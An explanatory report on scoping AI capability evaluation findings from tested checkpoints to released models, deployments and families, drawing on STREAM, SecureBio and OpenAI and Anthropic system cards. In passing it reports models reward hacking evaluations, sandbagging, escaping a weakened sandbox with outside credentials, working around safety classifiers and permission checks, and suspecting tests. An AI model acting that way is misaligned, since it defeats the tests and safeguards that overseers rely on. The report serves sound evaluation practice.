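# How capability evaluation reports should scope findings from tested checkpoints to model families, versions and deployments

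## Checkpoints, versions, families and deployments

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in some domain, such as finding flaws in software or planning a biology experiment. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations, such as the research group METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, run their own. Developers, customers and regulators use the written results to decide whether to release, buy or restrict a model.

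Each test involves one set of model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output) and one set of working conditions. Readers usually care about a different model or different conditions, such as the model on sale, a cheaper model in the same family, next month's update, or a product that adds filters and tools. The scope of a claim is the set of models, versions and conditions it covers. A report claims too much when that scope is wider than its evidence supports.

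### One training effort, many checkpoints

The developer of Tamarack 3, an invented model, begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Throughout both stages, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the word "snapshot".

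Checkpoints differ in how they were trained as well as in age. One from the end of pre-training may respond to an exam question with another exam question, because it has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's survey of testing practice, notes that a benchmark run on an early-stage model might not be informative before fine-tuning. Later, the developer may split off a variant without refusal training so that testers can see what the model does when it never declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with that model, calls such a variant "helpful-only". The release candidate comes near the end and is the checkpoint the developer intends to ship unless the last tests turn up a problem. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during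 training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

A released version is the set of weights that a developer makes available under a stated name and date. The name does not reliably identify the weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, some with harmlessness training and some without, so two reports on "the same model" can be based on different checkpoints. Two names can also refer to identical weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users.

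Those two are different deployments. A deployment is a version as served to particular users, with its own prompts, tools, safeguards and hosting. The same weights also power Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, so one checkpoint has at least three deployments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next generation, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* lists three outside cloud services that offer Fable 5.2 alongside Anthropic's own platforms. Deployment can also come before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats employees' use of a model for practical work as a separate stage between sandboxed research and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage.

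A model family consists of models that share a developer's name or lineage, such as different sizes or successive generations. A model class is a larger group of models that share some property, such as open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) or the frontier models of a given year. Developers use both words more loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses "family" for Sol, Terra and Luna, three models released together at different prices and speeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses "Sonnet family" and "Sonnet-class" a few lines apart for what looks like the same line of models. An evaluator who uses either word needs to list the models it covers.

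### Five extensions of a finding

Suppose an evaluator tests the Tamarack 3 release candidate of 4 May. Given a command line and a fixed limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the model writes a working exploit for a known flaw in a web server. The finding is about that checkpoint in that test setup. A report can extend this finding in five ways, each of which can be wrong for a different reason.

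| Extension | Claim about Tamarack | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| To the released version | Tamarack 3, released on 1 June, can write the exploit | Post-training continued after 4 May |
| To later or modified versions | Tamarack 3.1 can, and so can customers' fine-tuned copies | New training weakened the skill |
| To a family or class | All Tamarack 3 models can | Tamarack 3 Small never acquired the skill |
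| To a deployment | A user of the Tamarack chat product can obtain the exploit | A filter blocks the request, or the product has no command line |
| To models not yet built | Tamarack 4 will be able to | The developer changes its training methods or priorities |

A single sentence often combines several of these extensions. For example, "Tamarack users can now generate exploits" extends a finding about the May checkpoint to the June release and to a product that uses it, and also to version 3.1 if that later version is already out.

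All the failures in the table are plausible. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's newsletter review of the system card, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Models in the same family can also differ. OpenAI's assessment of its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, puts Astra at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol below it, so a single finding on that threshold for all of GPT-6.2 would have been wrong for one of them.

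Readers can mistake a forecast in a report for a test result. Anthropic's policy on AI research and development sets a threshold that applies when the company will "observe or expect" a given speed-up in progress. In its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current ones (quoted by thezvi). A reader who saw only "threshold met" would probably assume that tests had shown the speed-up.

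METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) limits its judgement that catastrophic risk was low to "July 15th models". The judgement therefore does not cover two further internal Anthropic models whose training runs, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, ended between August and October.

### Why success and failure extend differently

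A rule-in claim is a conclusion that a capability is present, and a rule-out claim is a conclusion that it is absent or below a stated level. They need different evidence, as some notation helps show. Let *p*(*w*, *s*) be the chance that a model with weights *w* completes a task in setup *s*, which includes the prompts, tools, computing budget, any active safeguards and the scaffold (the software that lets a model act over many steps, also called a harness). Let *S* be the set of all setups that the relevant users or attackers could plausibly build. For most risk questions, the capability of *w* is the maximum of *p*(*w*, *s*) over *S*. Any one test estimates *p* at a single point in *S*, where the value cannot exceed that maximum, so a test result is a lower bound on the capability.

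For a rule-in claim, a lower bound is enough. If the May checkpoint writes one working exploit, it has shown that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. Even a rare success may matter: at a success rate of 2% per attempt, someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has an 87% chance of getting at least one. But the success must be genuine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives METR's test of GPT-5.4 as a cautionary example. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and without those runs the estimate fell to about 6 hours.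 Contamination, where the answers were in the training data or could be found by a web search, also produces false successes.

Failure supports a much weaker conclusion. If the Tamarack checkpoint fails 50 times out of 50, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 5.8%. That figure applies only to the setup tested, not to a better scaffold or a bigger budget. The evaluator has shown that the test did not elicit the capability, where elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Better elicitation can improve results considerably. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving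 the relevant context during long runs.

So a rule-out claim also needs evidence about the elicitation. The evaluator has to show that the setup was close to the best that the people of concern could build, and that more effort had stopped improving performance. The evaluator also has to treat three cases separately: refusals, which don't show whether the model could do the task; broken tasks, which no model could solve; and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

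METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in the system card, illustrates how much evidence even a hedged rule-out requires. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects spanning several weeks. It based this conclusion on below-expert results on the two evaluations that demanded the most judgement, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and a source it could not disclose, which gave it more confidence about the upper bound. Anthropic based its own conclusion mainly on its staff's extensive daily use of the model. Such evidence is untidy, but many skilled people trying to get real work out of a model amount to a serious attempt at elicitation.

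To save effort, developers sometimes compare a new model with one already judged safe without safeguards. If the new model is broadly weaker, they conclude that its risk is acceptable too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. This reasoning works only if testers elicited both models' capabilities equally well. A new model that merely refuses more often will look weaker than it is.

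### Why neither kind of claim passes to other weights

Both kinds of claim are about *p*(*w*, *s*) for one particular *w*. If the weights change, the bounds no longer apply unless there is a reason to carry them over. Anthropic reports a test in which models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Out of 250 attempts each, Opus 5 succeeded in 131, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. On another test, of open-source software, Mythos 5.1 reached the top exploit grade on more targets than Mythos 5 (17 against 13) but was no better at finding vulnerabilities, scoring above zero in 78.7% of trials against 80.0%. Because one narrow skill can improve while a related one does not, a general impression that two versions are "about the same" is weak evidence that a specific finding carries over. Training can also take a skill away, as the stronger early version of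 Mythos 5.2 suggests.

Safeguards can change a model's test results even when the weights stay fixed. On most interfaces, when classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable's scores were almost identical to those of Opus 4.8. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account could measure this carefully and report that Fable 5.1 is no advance on Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. That conclusion would be fair for the deployment but badly wrong for the weights, which produced 245 Firefox exploits with safeguards off. Anthropic considers breaking through the safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible, so the capability remains available to anyone who manages it and to every vetted user whose access removes the block.

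### Capability and propensity

A model's capability (what it can do) and its propensity (what it tends to do) need separate tests. Anthropic ran both on Opus 5 for online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running such a campaign without human help, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could do the tasks, and the helpful-only result could not show how often the released model would comply.

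In the notation above, capability is a maximum over setups. Propensity is closer to an average of how often a behaviour occurs across the situations a model encounters, weighted by how often it encounters each one. A different mix of situations can change this average even if the model's weights and the maximum stay the same. One observed instance shows that a model can do something but gives little evidence of how often it will.

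Propensity is also more sensitive than capability to the exact checkpoint, because post-training works on tendencies directly. A modest amount of further training can add or remove a habit of refusing, while a difficult technical skill usually takes far more to build. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of three versions in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine the model. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios were solvable only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Even the last figure means more than 50 scenarios, so all three versions are capable of this. The tendency fell while hacking skill apparently rose. A Mozilla engineer credited Mythos 5.2 with roughly double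 the vulnerability discovery of Mythos 5.1. A report that applied Mythos 5.1's 21% to Mythos 5.2 would have overstated the newer version's rate almost sevenfold.

Context matters as much. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (instructions the product adds to every conversation) includes safety guidance. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, it saw the model work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure and the 21% count different behaviours in different units, so their ratio means little and neither could substitute for the other. Methods for measuring propensity are also less settled. OpenAI left propensity claims out of its playbook on the ground that nobody yet understands well enough how the choice of harness affects them. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed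 suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, which adds doubt about whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in deployment.

Developers still extend propensity findings from one release to another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, for Mythos 5, and added that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is a good argument about the weights' tendencies in comparable settings. It would cover less of what a user of the later Fable 5.1 encounters, because some of the answers come from Opus 4.8.

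## Recording exactly which model was tested

A score for "Fable 5.1" might describe the Fable 5.1 weights or, if the classifiers were on, the older Opus 4.8. Readers can tell which only from the evaluator's record of the test. Any claim about scope depends on that record, so it should let an outsider work out which weights produced each score, under what conditions, and how those weights relate to the ones the developer released.

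### The fields of the record

For the May test of Tamarack 3, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and date | tamarack-3-rc2, saved 2026-05-04, 16:20 UTC | Which of several checkpoints "Tamarack 3" means |
| Relation to the released version | Different weights; post-training continued until 26 May | Whether the finding is already about the June release |
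| Safeguards | Refusal training present; input and output filters off | Whether a failure was a refusal, a block or a lack of skill |
| Reasoning setting | Highest of four levels | Whether the model could have tried harder |
| Scaffold and limits | Command line, 2 million tokens, one attempt per task | Whether a bigger budget would change the score |
| Access | 6 to 13 May, through the developer's API | What the developer was serving at the time |
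| Source of each result | Exploit test: rc2. Chemistry quiz: rc1 | Which weights a given number describes |

The identifier has to pick out one set of weights, and a product name is not specific enough to do that. A date and time is usually sufficient. A developer can also publish a hash, a short string computed from the weights file that changes if any weight changes.

Comparison models need identifiers too. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) used figures from the latest versions of live models such as o1 and warned that these might differ slightly from the values published at launch. The same warning appears in OpenAI's card for a later model, *GPT-5.5 Instant*. If o1 scores two points lower in one card than in another, a reader needs the version dates to judge whether the model changed or the test was noisy.

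Exact access dates help identify the tested checkpoint when the model's label doesn't. An outside evaluator typically works through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) and sees the label but not the weights file. If the developer replaces the model behind that label during testing, the evaluator may not notice, but the developer can later use the dates to check which checkpoint was in use. The dates also show how long the evaluators had for testing. METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, for example, spanned 15 days.

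"Safeguards off" is too vague an entry because it could refer to either of two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while filters sit outside the model and a developer can switch them off without changing it. OpenAI reports running the GPT-5.5 Instant tests on "the base model, without system-level safeguards". In technical writing, "base model" usually means a model that has had only pre-training, but OpenAI evidently means the finished model without its filters, since it wanted to know whether the model's own behaviour met its safety bar. A reader who took the term in its usual sense would misunderstand every number in the table.

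OpenAI reports that it and Anthropic both relaxed "some model-external safeguards" when they tested each other's models, but readers can't tell from that wording which safeguards stayed on. OpenAI was more precise about other settings. It ran all its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API, usually with reasoning enabled, and marked results "no thinking" when it turned reasoning off.

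The number of attempts allowed can change a score as much as a new model does. Evaluators often report pass@*k*, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' methods by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists one developer that reported pass@30 on cybersecurity challenges and another that reported pass@12. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt at every task, its expected score is 46% at pass@12 and 79% at pass@30. A reader who didn't know the values of *k* could mistake that difference for a large gap in skill.

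Finally, each result needs a label naming the checkpoint that produced it. During the vision tests of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave its red teamers (people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour) several checkpoints of each model and grouped the checkpoints together in the results. Suppose one Tamarack checkpoint refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and the next refuses 60. The pooled rate of 75% matches neither checkpoint, and if the developer ships the later one, it overstates the released model's refusal rate by 15 percentage points. OpenAI at least disclosed the grouping, so readers know they can't attribute the results to a single checkpoint.

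### STREAM's criterion on model versions

In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al.) proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Version 1 covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information printed in the report counts. The grade covers only the reporting, so a poorly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

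Criterion 3(i) asks which versions of the model the developer tested. It has four parts.

Under part A, the developer identifies which tested instances were identical to the deployed model, or makes clear that none were. The phrase "a near-final version of the model" does not fully meet this, because a reader might take "near-final" to mean practically identical.

Under Part B, a developer whose evaluation includes any instance other than the deployed one states which instances had the full set of deployment safeguards during the test and which had a reduced set. The version with fewer safeguards can score lower. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests, and they suggest that fine-tuning a model to be helpful-only may damage its performance. A reader who sees one unlabelled score therefore cannot tell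 whether it is too high or too low for the deployed model.

If the evaluation did not include the deployed version, Part C requires the developer to estimate the difference in capability between the deployed model and at least one tested instance. This is because earlier snapshots may have substantially different capabilities, often weaker ones. Parts A and B are among the minimum requirements for partial credit, while full credit also requires this estimate.

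McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that no established method for this estimate exists, so they accept whatever approach the evaluator finds most reasonable. The developer could run both versions on a benchmark where neither is close to the maximum score, or describe how their training differed, for instance in length, and suggest the likely effect on performance. A brief qualitative description is also enough, which makes this the weakest part of the criterion, since a developer could write "the released model is slightly stronger" without support. Even so, the developer would have made a claim that someone else could later check.

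For Tamarack, a better entry would be that the May checkpoint scored 61% on a public biology benchmark and the June release 64%, and that the developer expects a similar gain on its restricted chemistry test. The benchmark scores are measurements, but the expected gain is based on the assumption that one skill changed about as much as another, which did not hold for cyber skills between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

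Under Part D, the developer may describe its versions once, but must label the versions used in each evaluation to match those descriptions.

The standard includes a sample answer for an invented model, Apex 2.7. It lists "Apex 2.7-pre", a near-final version without mitigations, and "Apex 2.7-post", which had mitigations and was identical to the public release. This covers nearly everything the criterion requires, but the date formats are inconsistent. The later checkpoint is dated 15/12/2024, with the day first, and the release 1/20/2025, with the month first. The earlier checkpoint, dated 1/11/2024, could therefore be from 1 November, about six weeks before the later one, or from 11 January, eleven months before it. The difference matters to anyone estimating how much the model changed between the two checkpoints. A year-first format, such as 2024-11-01 for 1 November, would avoid the ambiguity.

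Two neighbouring criteria cover most of the remaining fields in the Tamarack record. Under 3(ii), the developer lists the safeguards active in each test, describes any attempts to get around them and, where relevant, discloses how much refusals affected the results. Under 3(iii), the developer describes the prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold. Full credit also requires resource ceilings and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Neither criterion requires access dates, which an outside evaluator needs but a developer testing its own weights can probably do without.

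Earlier proposals, as McCaslin and colleagues summarise them, focus less on identifying the tested model. Bommasani and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Reports would have developers publish prompting methods, fine-tuning strategies and code along with their results. Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources and data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Paskov and colleagues' checklist includes compute budgets and a preregistered analysis plan. An evaluator could satisfy much of this and still leave readers unsure whether the tested weights were the ones on sale, a question part A settles.

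### Three model reports scored against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers did not write them to meet it. They were also among the most detailed reports of the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its evaluations.

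For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored every applicable criterion independently. All three then discussed the scores and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. Before finalising their judgements, the group sent them to each company's safety team and invited objections.

Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied. The count of 16 combines the best practice from every report, and no single evaluation came close to it.

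| Model report | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one laboratory-protocol test; 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any evaluation |

Among the seven unmet criteria, Reed and colleagues stress example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. They don't discuss version reporting separately. They published the reasons for each rating, including those on 3(i), in a spreadsheet with the paper. The totals above can't replace those reasons, because a report that scored 11 of 20 might have identified its checkpoints perfectly or not at all.

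The o3 system card illustrates the problem. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, and METR evaluated the earlier checkpoints. OpenAI reported METR's time horizons, about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, under the names of the released models. A reader who skipped the sentence about earlier checkpoints would take these for measurements of the released models. OpenAI's summary does not estimate how much the released models differed from those checkpoints. An estimate like the one in part C would fill this gap, even though METR was testing autonomy, which STREAM version 1 does not cover.

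Later that year, Anthropic ran the final rounds of its safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Readers of those results don't need to estimate how the tested model differs from the released one. Any results from earlier rounds would still need labels identifying the version tested.

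A case study by Reed and colleagues suggests that such an estimate can depend on the test format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format where the model must find every correct answer. When it later ran both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain everything. Still, a developer who used the easier format to compare a checkpoint with its release could miss a substantial difference.

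### SecureBio's report on two GPT-5.5 checkpoints

SecureBio, which builds tests of models' knowledge of biology and biosecurity, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. API-level filtering of biological content was off throughout. SecureBio calls the older checkpoint Pre-Release Checkpoint 1 and the newer one Pre-Release Checkpoint 2, and generally uses those labels when it reports results.

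| Part of the assessment | Checkpoint | Recorded conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four question-and-answer tests | 2 | "xhigh" reasoning | 52.0% on virology, 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on human pathogens, 53.2% on rare expert knowledge |
| Refusal test | 2 | Filters off | Refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 |
| Three computer-based laboratory tasks | 2 | Named harness and tools, 10 runs | Matched or beat GPT-5.4 on each task |
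| Protein-design workflow | 2 | Python, command line and biology tools, at least 20 runs per task | Frequent refusals left little usable data |
| Expert conversations | 1 and 2 | Three specialists, about 22 hours in total | Usually redirected risky requests to safer, general answers |

This much detail lets a reader attribute every score to Checkpoint 2, but some parts of the record are less complete. For example, SecureBio gives the reasoning setting for the four question-and-answer tests, but its text on the agentic tasks describes only the harness and tools.

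SecureBio introduces two checkpoints, but its summaries don't consistently identify which one they describe. It writes that "the pre-release model performed highly across all evaluations", although all the scores come from Checkpoint 2 and experts tested Checkpoint 1 only through conversation. Its summary of the expert conversations also mixes the two checkpoints in one sentence, which first describes one instance in which "the model" misread a paper and then what "they" generally did well. The detailed section attributes the misreadings to Checkpoint 2 and calls them occasional.

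In a more serious case, Checkpoint 1 refused to provide exact genetic sequences but suggested specific changes to a virus when the prompt already contained the sequence. SecureBio does not report whether Checkpoint 2 did the same. Someone who remembers only that "the pre-release model" did this could attribute it to the newer checkpoint, or to GPT-5.5 as released, without evidence about either.

SecureBio also doesn't explain how either checkpoint relates to the weights that OpenAI released. "Pre-release" only describes when the checkpoints were tested, and a launch candidate tested in early April could be released unchanged some weeks later. SecureBio may not have known whether the weights changed. McCaslin and colleagues advise companies to have outside evaluators fill in the parts of a report that those evaluators know best. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should supply this information.

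SecureBio's refusal test contains 542 prompts, some that it thinks a model should refuse and others that it thinks a model should answer. Checkpoint 2 answered the benign prompts about as readily as GPT-5.4 but refused fewer of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4's refusals included blocks by OpenAI's safety classifiers, which were off for Checkpoint 2, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately Checkpoint 2 would refuse in deployment.

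Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4's weights refuse 70 of 100 harmful prompts and its classifiers block 20 more. A new checkpoint that refuses 80 on its own would look worse than GPT-5.4's combined 90, even though its weights refuse more. In the notation *p*(*w*, *s*), both the weights and the setup have changed, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to either one alone. SecureBio would have needed to test GPT-5.4 with its classifiers off to isolate the effect of the weights, or Checkpoint 2 with the deployment classifiers on to learn about the product.

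SecureBio's report on the laboratory tasks records this properly by counting "content filter" blocks separately from "model refusal", where the model itself declines or answers only in part because of safety concerns. In one protein-design task, every run of Checkpoint 2 contained a refusal, but the model often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A 100% refusal rate alone would have suggested that the model gave no help. SecureBio therefore reports accuracy both over all runs and excluding runs that contained a refusal.

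### Withheld details and third-party attestation

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out of a public report. McCaslin and colleagues accept that certain details could create national security risks or reveal proprietary methods. They changed or dropped criteria that biosecurity experts, evaluators and people familiar with company testing flagged as sensitive. Reed and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found may have similar motives, since details of elicitation might help attackers or have commercial value, and published test questions could end up in training data. The companies may also have had other reasons, such as haste, because developers often write model reports to tight commercial schedules.

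STREAM allows developers to handle sensitive details through third-party attestation. The developer withholds the details from the public but gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and confirms in the report that it has done so. The independent body then provides a statement about what it saw. A developer that follows this procedure loses no credit for the omission. McCaslin and colleagues give methods for defeating safeguards and sensitive elicitation details as suitable cases, and allow attestation for other information when a developer reasonably believes that publishing it would be against the public interest.

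Security is a weak reason for not disclosing exactly which model was tested. An attacker learns almost nothing from a checkpoint's label and date, though a competitor might learn something about the developer's training timetable. Attestation could address that concern with little effort. The developer would give an institute the hashes of the tested and released weights, and the institute would publish one sentence confirming that they match, or that they differ and that post-training continued for, for example, three more weeks.

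The value of such a statement depends on what the independent body could inspect. SecureBio could confirm its access dates, harness and reasoning setting from its own logs. API access would not let it confirm that Checkpoint 2 had the same weights as the GPT-5.5 that customers use, because that requires examining both sets of weights.

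## From a pre-release checkpoint to the released model

Most outside evaluators, like SecureBio, test before release and can't inspect the weights that the developer ships. Some reasons for thinking a finding still holds after any later training are much stronger than others, so evaluators should word their conclusions to match the reason they have.

### Five grades of evidence

The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest, using the invented Tamarack 3, whose checkpoint of 4 May wrote a working exploit.

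| Evidence linking the checkpoint to the release | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Matching hashes, or an independent body, show that the weights are identical | "Tamarack 3, as released on 1 June, can write this exploit." |
| The weights differ, but the evaluator repeats every test on the release | "Tamarack 3, as released, wrote the exploit in 6 of 10 attempts." |
| The weights differ, and the evaluator repeats some of the tests | "On the four tests repeated, the release scored within 5 points of the May checkpoint. The other six results come from the May checkpoint and probably still hold." |
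| The weights differ, and the developer describes the later training | "The May checkpoint wrote the exploit. The developer reports no further cybersecurity training, so the release can probably write it too, but nobody has tested this." |
| Nobody outside the developer knows how the two are related | "A checkpoint dated 4 May wrote the exploit." |

If the tested checkpoint and the released model have identical weights, the original result applies to the released model. The Future of Life Institute compared biosecurity testing at eight developers and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final rounds on the version they released. It did not note this for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, but that doesn't prove they tested a different version.

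Even when the weights are identical, a model may be tested under different settings from those used in the released product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with extra computing run in parallel while it answers. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks this setting could materially change the risk.

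When evaluators re-run every test on the released model, the new scores replace the checkpoint's, which become background. This is often impractical, particularly for tests that need weeks of work by human experts, so evaluators usually compromise by repeating a subset. The best tests to repeat are those that came closest to changing the conclusion and those that the later training was most likely to affect. Evaluators should choose them before seeing any new scores.

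An evaluator who repeats only the tests that finish in time can overestimate the model's accuracy. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes an attempt to run OpenAI's o3 at its highest reasoning setting on 100 puzzles. The model returned answers to only 37, of which 82% were correct. It was more accurate on the puzzles it answered early than on those it answered later, and the puzzles it didn't answer tended to be ones it also failed at lower settings. The foundation therefore kept the 82% off its leaderboard.

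A developer's account of the later training is weaker evidence because it contains no measurement of the capability in question. The most useful accounts give the length, data and goals of that training and any change in general benchmark scores. The evaluator should attribute the account to the developer and report it separately from the test results.

An evaluator who doesn't know what changed after the checkpoint can still publish the finding, but only about the checkpoint. Readers may reasonably guess that a skill present in the checkpoint is also present in the released model. They have much less reason to assume that a skill absent from the checkpoint is still absent at release, since more training usually makes a model stronger.

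### How OpenAI has carried results over

The 5 December 2024 version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* states in a single sentence that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models" and that exact figures for the model in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. "Slightly" implies that the versions are nearly equivalent, but OpenAI did not quantify the difference.

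On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a list of the checkpoints it had tested. It tested refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour on the version released on 5 December. The external red teaming and the preparedness evaluations, which are OpenAI's tests for severe risks such as help with weapons, used an earlier "near-final" checkpoint. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI improved how well the model followed formats and instructions. It described these changes as incremental post-training on the same base model and determined that "prior frontier testing results are applicable".

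This is evidence of the fourth grade, a developer's account, and a fairly weak example. Because the base model was unchanged, o1 is unlikely to have acquired much new knowledge of biology in the meantime. But in tests where a model has to issue commands over many steps, it can fail because it formats a command wrongly or loses track of an instruction. Better format following could raise those scores without any new knowledge, so the changes OpenAI named could have affected the results it wanted to keep. Repeating a few of the multi-step tests would have shown whether this happened.

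The list was also less useful because it appeared after OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December. A footnote excludes that model from the card.

thezvi complained in his newsletter post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card "was largely not testing o1". That criticism is fair for the dangerous-capability tests but not for the refusal and jailbreak tests. A separate complaint was that o1's scores on many preparedness tests were too low to be believable, even for a weaker checkpoint. Testing the released weights would have answered the first complaint but not the second, which is about elicitation.

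OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for its next small reasoning model, relies much less on results from earlier checkpoints. Only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI ran everything else on the final model. It also made a narrower claim about the red teaming, that the "risk recommendations" based on it remained valid. A recommendation can remain valid even when a change in the model would alter the score behind it. OpenAI added that "o3-mini" meant the launched checkpoint unless otherwise noted, so unlabelled figures refer to that checkpoint.

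OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 6 August, while other products kept the July versions. It uses different evidence for each kind of severe risk.

| Domain | Evidence for the August versions | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | New runs of six of the seven tests for Sol | High, below Critical |
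| Cybersecurity | Tests of "near-final, representative checkpoints" | High, below Critical |
| AI self-improvement | No new tests; Sol resembled its July version on "several intelligence evaluations" | Below High |

The biology evidence is the strongest. On a test of predicting which designed proteins will bind to a target, Sol scored 7.6% in July and 5.27% in August, against a Critical threshold of 30%. On a DNA design test, its score fell from 13.7% to 12.55%, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI skipped the remaining test, on packaging viral shells, because its rule for the Critical level requires a model to reach the threshold on a majority of the three tests, and two scores were already below their thresholds. That is a sound reason to skip the test, but readers still don't know how the August version would have scored, and the July version's 0.529 was not so far below the threshold of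 0.600.

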